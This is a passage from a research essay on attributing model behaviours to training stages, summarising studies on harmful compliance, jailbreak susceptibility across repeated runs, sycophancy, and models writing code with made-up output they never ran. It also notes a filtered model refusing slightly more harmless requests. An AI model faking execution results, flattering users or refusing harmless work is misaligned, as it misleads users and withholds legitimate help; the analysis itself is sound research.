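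| Change to the preference data | Fall in the rate of harmful responses |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

They also removed pairs at random, to separate the effect of removing the flagged pairs from the effect of training on less data. Removing the flagged pairs didn't noticeably affect mathematics or instruction following, but the model refused slightly more harmless requests.

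The 63% is direct evidence that 8% of the data taught the model much of this behaviour. The other two figures are harder to interpret as contributions. Swapping the labels does more than undo what the pairs taught, because it trains the model to refuse such requests. Dropping four of the 20 models that wrote the responses also removes a lot of unrelated data, since it cuts about 37% of all pairs if the 20 models contributed equally. The percentages also can't be added, because the groups of pairs overlap and may interact, as training stages do.

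Suppose interpolating between these SFT and DPO checkpoints showed that compliance rises with α. Goodfire's retrained models would support the claim that the DPO update causes compliance, but they would refute the claim that preference tuning as such causes it, because DPO on the other 92% of the pairs produced much less compliance. Goodfire also found pairs on harmful prompts where the preferred response was the refusal. The DPO update is therefore the net result of data that pushed compliance in opposite directions, and scaling the update scales both effects.

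As with reward-specific policies, subtracting the filtered DPO model's weights from the original's gives the change due to the removed pairs, plus chance variation. Researchers could scale that difference and check whether compliance changes with it while the other effects of DPO stay the same. To make claims about the finished OLMo 2 model, they would also have to rerun RLVR, which might strengthen or weaken the effect of the removal.

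### Behaviour that returns after its deletion from the data

Removing examples of a behaviour from a stage's training data doesn't always remove the behaviour, even when that stage made it more common. In *Intervention-Certified Amplification*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the base model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. In 26.5% of these, the model had written Python code and its supposed output without running the code. They deleted every marker of a Python code block from the data and trained the model with a mixture of SFT and RL. They also tried SFT on a different model's solutions, which contained no such code.

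| Training | Training solutions with unexecuted code, in % | Test answers with unexecuted code, in % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RL alone | no solutions used | 9.2 |
| SFT on the model's own solutions | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| SFT and RL mixed, own solutions | 26.5 | 44.2 |
| SFT and RL mixed, own solutions after deletion | 0 | 29.0 |
| SFT on another model's solutions | 0 | 45.8 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training reactivated a habit from pre-training. The last row is the better evidence for this, because deleting the markers may have left code-like text in the model's own solutions. Dropping the flagged solutions didn't help either, and left the rate at 33%. Giving them less weight in the SFT part of the loss lowered the rate to 11–14%. All the results come from one small model family. Measuring how much SFT added would also require the base model's rate on the same test, because the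 base model already wrote such code in about a quarter of its correct training solutions.

If a behaviour survives data removal, the training stage may still have caused it. Interpolation could test for this when data removal can't. If unexecuted code became more common as α increased from the base model towards the model trained on another model's solutions, the update would be raising its frequency even though the data contained no examples of it.

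### Comparing the released checkpoints

The cheapest evidence about stages comes from testing the checkpoints that developers have already released. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave OLMo 2 7B prompts that assign a task to each of several items, add distracting text and then ask for the task of one item. They counted the wrong answers in 400 trials:

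| Checkpoint | Wrong answers | Share of the previous checkpoint's errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 194 | |
| After SFT | 58 | 70% |
| After DPO | 49 | 16% |
| After RLVR | 48 | 2% |

Ravulapalli and Chadha trained no models themselves, and they call these contrasts observational and unable to isolate the effect of any one training objective. Each stage of the released pipeline changed the data, the objective and the length of training together, and the stages ran in only one order. The counts show that the SFT stage, as the developers ran it, removed most of the errors, but not that imitation was the reason. Training on the same data with another objective might have removed them too, and interpolation couldn't rule that out.

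They also don't show that DPO is bad at teaching this skill. Only 58 errors remained when DPO began, and DPO applied directly to the base model might have removed many of the 136 errors that SFT removed. Testing this would require running DPO on the base model. The fall from 58 to 49 errors could also be chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 10 if the trials are independent.

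In a version of OLMo 3 7B that went straight from pre-training to RL on code, accuracy on a harder form of the task fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of RL. The model, data and difficulty all differ, so this doesn't contradict the OLMo 2 result, where the DPO and RLVR models differed by one error. But it is a reason not to assume that RL usually has so small an effect.

### RL after different amounts of SFT

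Rerunning a stage from several starting points shows how much its effect depends on earlier training. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. Accuracy under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept improving. RL after SFT restored much of the lost accuracy.

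Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, a fuller version of the study, also trained two Qwen models on general reasoning data, followed by RL on mathematics. There the out-of-distribution score is an average over six public benchmarks. The last column of the table divides what RL regained by what SFT had lost:

| Model and test | Best score during SFT, in % | End of SFT, in % | After RL, in % | Share of the loss regained |
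| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 11B, card game | 17.5 | 9.0 | 15.4 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, card game | 19.7 | 17.1 | 19.7 | nearly 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, six benchmarks | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, six benchmarks | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 | 36% |

For the card game, the first paper claims a recovery of up to 99% for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The percentages fit a test of 234 problems. If that is the test size, Qwen lost only six correct answers during SFT and regained six, so its figure rests on very few problems. Llama lost 20 and regained 15, which is 75%. The claimed 85% matches a different score for the RL model, 16.2%, given later in the paper. The paper is an early draft with to-do notes still in the text, which may explain the mismatch.

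The later version reports a more informative experiment, in which Jin and colleagues started RL from many SFT checkpoints of the Llama model, from step 0 to step 1,600. RL restored the lost ability only when it started between about step 420 and step 1,200, and it hardly ever beat the best SFT checkpoint. Between those steps, the SFT model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the problems under the familiar rule. Jin and colleagues attribute the limited range to RL needing a balance of successes and failures. RL gives a model too few rewards to learn from if it nearly always fails, and can correct little if it nearly always succeeds.

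So the size of RL's contribution in this pipeline depends on how long SFT ran, much as in the earlier example where RL closed half of whatever distance remained after SFT.

The benchmark averages also combine different effects. In the 7B model, instruction following fell by 9.2 points during SFT, and RL regained only 0.2 of them. On two tests of broad knowledge, RL raised the model's scores more than 4 points above those of its best SFT checkpoint. RL also restored some abilities, and the average shows all of these changes together as a recovery of 85%.

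Early in SFT, before any RL, the model had already reached about the same accuracy under the new card rule as the RL model, or better. This is evidence against the conclusion that RL taught the model to generalise. A dose-response curve from the last SFT checkpoint to the RL model would leave out those early checkpoints and would probably show accuracy rising with α, which would make that conclusion easy to draw.

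Researchers could also test whether undoing part of the SFT update recovers out-of-distribution performance as well as RL does. In a related experiment, Jin and colleagues restored the base model's singular directions in the first quarter of the SFT model's layers, which recovered 70% to 80% of the out-of-distribution performance without RL. Interpolating back towards the best SFT checkpoint would be a simpler test.

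### Repeating the same training

Two runs of the same recipe can produce models that behave differently. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They took 1-billion-parameter models pre-trained on 25 datasets, with three pre-training runs per dataset, and applied the same safety training to each in two separate runs, producing 150 models. They compared how often each model failed to refuse on each prompt.

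| What two models share | Correlation of their failure rates across prompts |
| --- | --- |
| The same pre-training run, with the safety data in a different order | 0.984 |
| The same pre-training data, in separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The prompts a model fails on therefore depend much more on the particular pre-training run than on the pre-training data. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove this variation. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pre-training run with the same seed, the correlation was only 0.844, because small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic grow during training.

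The high correlation in the first row is encouraging for studies that follow individual prompts along a line, since the models on such a line share a pre-training run. However, the pre-training data accounted for only 49% of the variation between models in average failure rate. The pre-training run accounted for 32% and the order of the post-training data for 19%. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per dataset.

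Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, asked whether a stage changes a model's internal activity by more than a repeat of the stage would. They used an auxiliary network to describe the activity of Qwen3-1.7B as a set of features. They recorded which features in one layer tended to be active with which in a later layer, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. The distance between two models is the share of all pairs found in either model that only one of them has.

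| Stage, starting from the base model | Distance between two runs | Distance from base to trained model | Runs further from the base than any two runs were from each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034 to 0.038 | 0.057 to 0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030 to 0.033 | 0.032 to 0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100 to 300 steps | 0.035 to 0.039 | 0.034 to 0.039 | 0 of 5 |

The effect of SFT is clearly larger than the variation between SFT runs, and the effect of DPO is borderline. The effect of this light use of GRPO can't be distinguished from run-to-run variation, although it did improve accuracy on its task. Chen and colleagues stress that the GRPO result is a failure to detect a change, not evidence that there was none. For example, if each run changed the same 18 pairings and 18 others unique to that run, each run would differ from the base in 36 pairings. Any two runs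 would also differ from each other in 36, even though half of each run's changes were shared. The same figures could also arise if the runs shared no changes and pairings close to the cut-off appeared and disappeared at random.

The number of repeated runs also limits how much confidence such a comparison can give. If the base model were no different from one more run, all k runs could still fall outside the range by chance, with a probability of up to 1/(k + 1), however large the gap. With four runs that bound is 1 in 5, and lowering it to the usual 5% level takes 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later did 20 runs of SFT, and all of them fell outside. Comparing two stages needs fewer runs. The distances for four SFT runs and four DPO runs didn't overlap, which would happen by chance with a probability of at most 1 in 35.

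They also had to withdraw a result suggesting that the effect of DPO grows with training. In their first analysis, the number of DPO runs outside the range rose from none at 12 steps to two at 29 and four at 60. But they had processed the base model and most of the trained models on different types of graphics card. When they processed all the models on one type, the counts were three, one and three.

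### Chance in a curve from one run

Because a stage's update comes from one run, every point on the curve contains the same chance variation. Suppose that three runs of preference tuning start from the same SFT checkpoint, and that sycophancy changes in proportion to each run's update:

| α | Run A, in % | Run B, in % | Run C, in % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
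| 1 | 36 | 40 | 44 |
| 1.5 | 44 | 50 | 56 |

Each run gives a perfectly straight line, and a single run would not show that the others differ. The gap between runs grows with α, from 8 points at the end of the stage to 12 points at α = 1.5, so extrapolation amplifies chance effects along with real ones. The lines agree at α = 0 only because the runs share an SFT checkpoint.

Researchers should plot repeated runs separately before averaging them. If sycophancy jumps at α = 0.5 in one run, 0.7 in another and 0.9 in a third, the average rises in smaller steps and can look gradual, even though the change was abrupt in every run.

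A single curve can support a claim about the released model, because that model has only one update, but not a claim about what preference tuning on those data usually does.

### Cost and strength of inference

The methods differ mainly in how much new training they need and in which causal claims they can test:

| Method | New training | Claim it can test | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
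| Interpolation and extrapolation | None | This update changes the behaviour by this much at strength α | What a different stage would have done |
| Released checkpoints | None | This stage changed the behaviour | Whether the data or the objective did it |
| Data removal | One run of the stage per dataset | These data contributed to the behaviour | Habits the stage can revive without examples |
| Other starting checkpoints | One run of the stage per checkpoint | The stage's effect depends on earlier training | Starting points nobody tried |
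| New seeds | One run of the stage per seed | The effect repeats | Whether it holds for another base model |

Choosing the data to remove can be cheap. Once the probe existed, Goodfire's ranking of the OLMo 2 preference pairs cost about $30 in compute, compared with about $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for using another language model as the judge. Retraining the model, including any later stages, adds to this cost. Repeating pre-training is far more expensive. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which each pre-training run of a 7B model took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours, which is why their own study stopped at 1 billion parameters.

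Interpolation takes so little compute that researchers can use it to help decide which models to train. If a curve suggests that half of the DPO update gives most of the benefit with little sycophancy, they can do one DPO run with a heavier KL penalty to test whether training would produce such a model. The code experiment included a similar check, which compared its interpolated models with policies trained at intermediate strictness.
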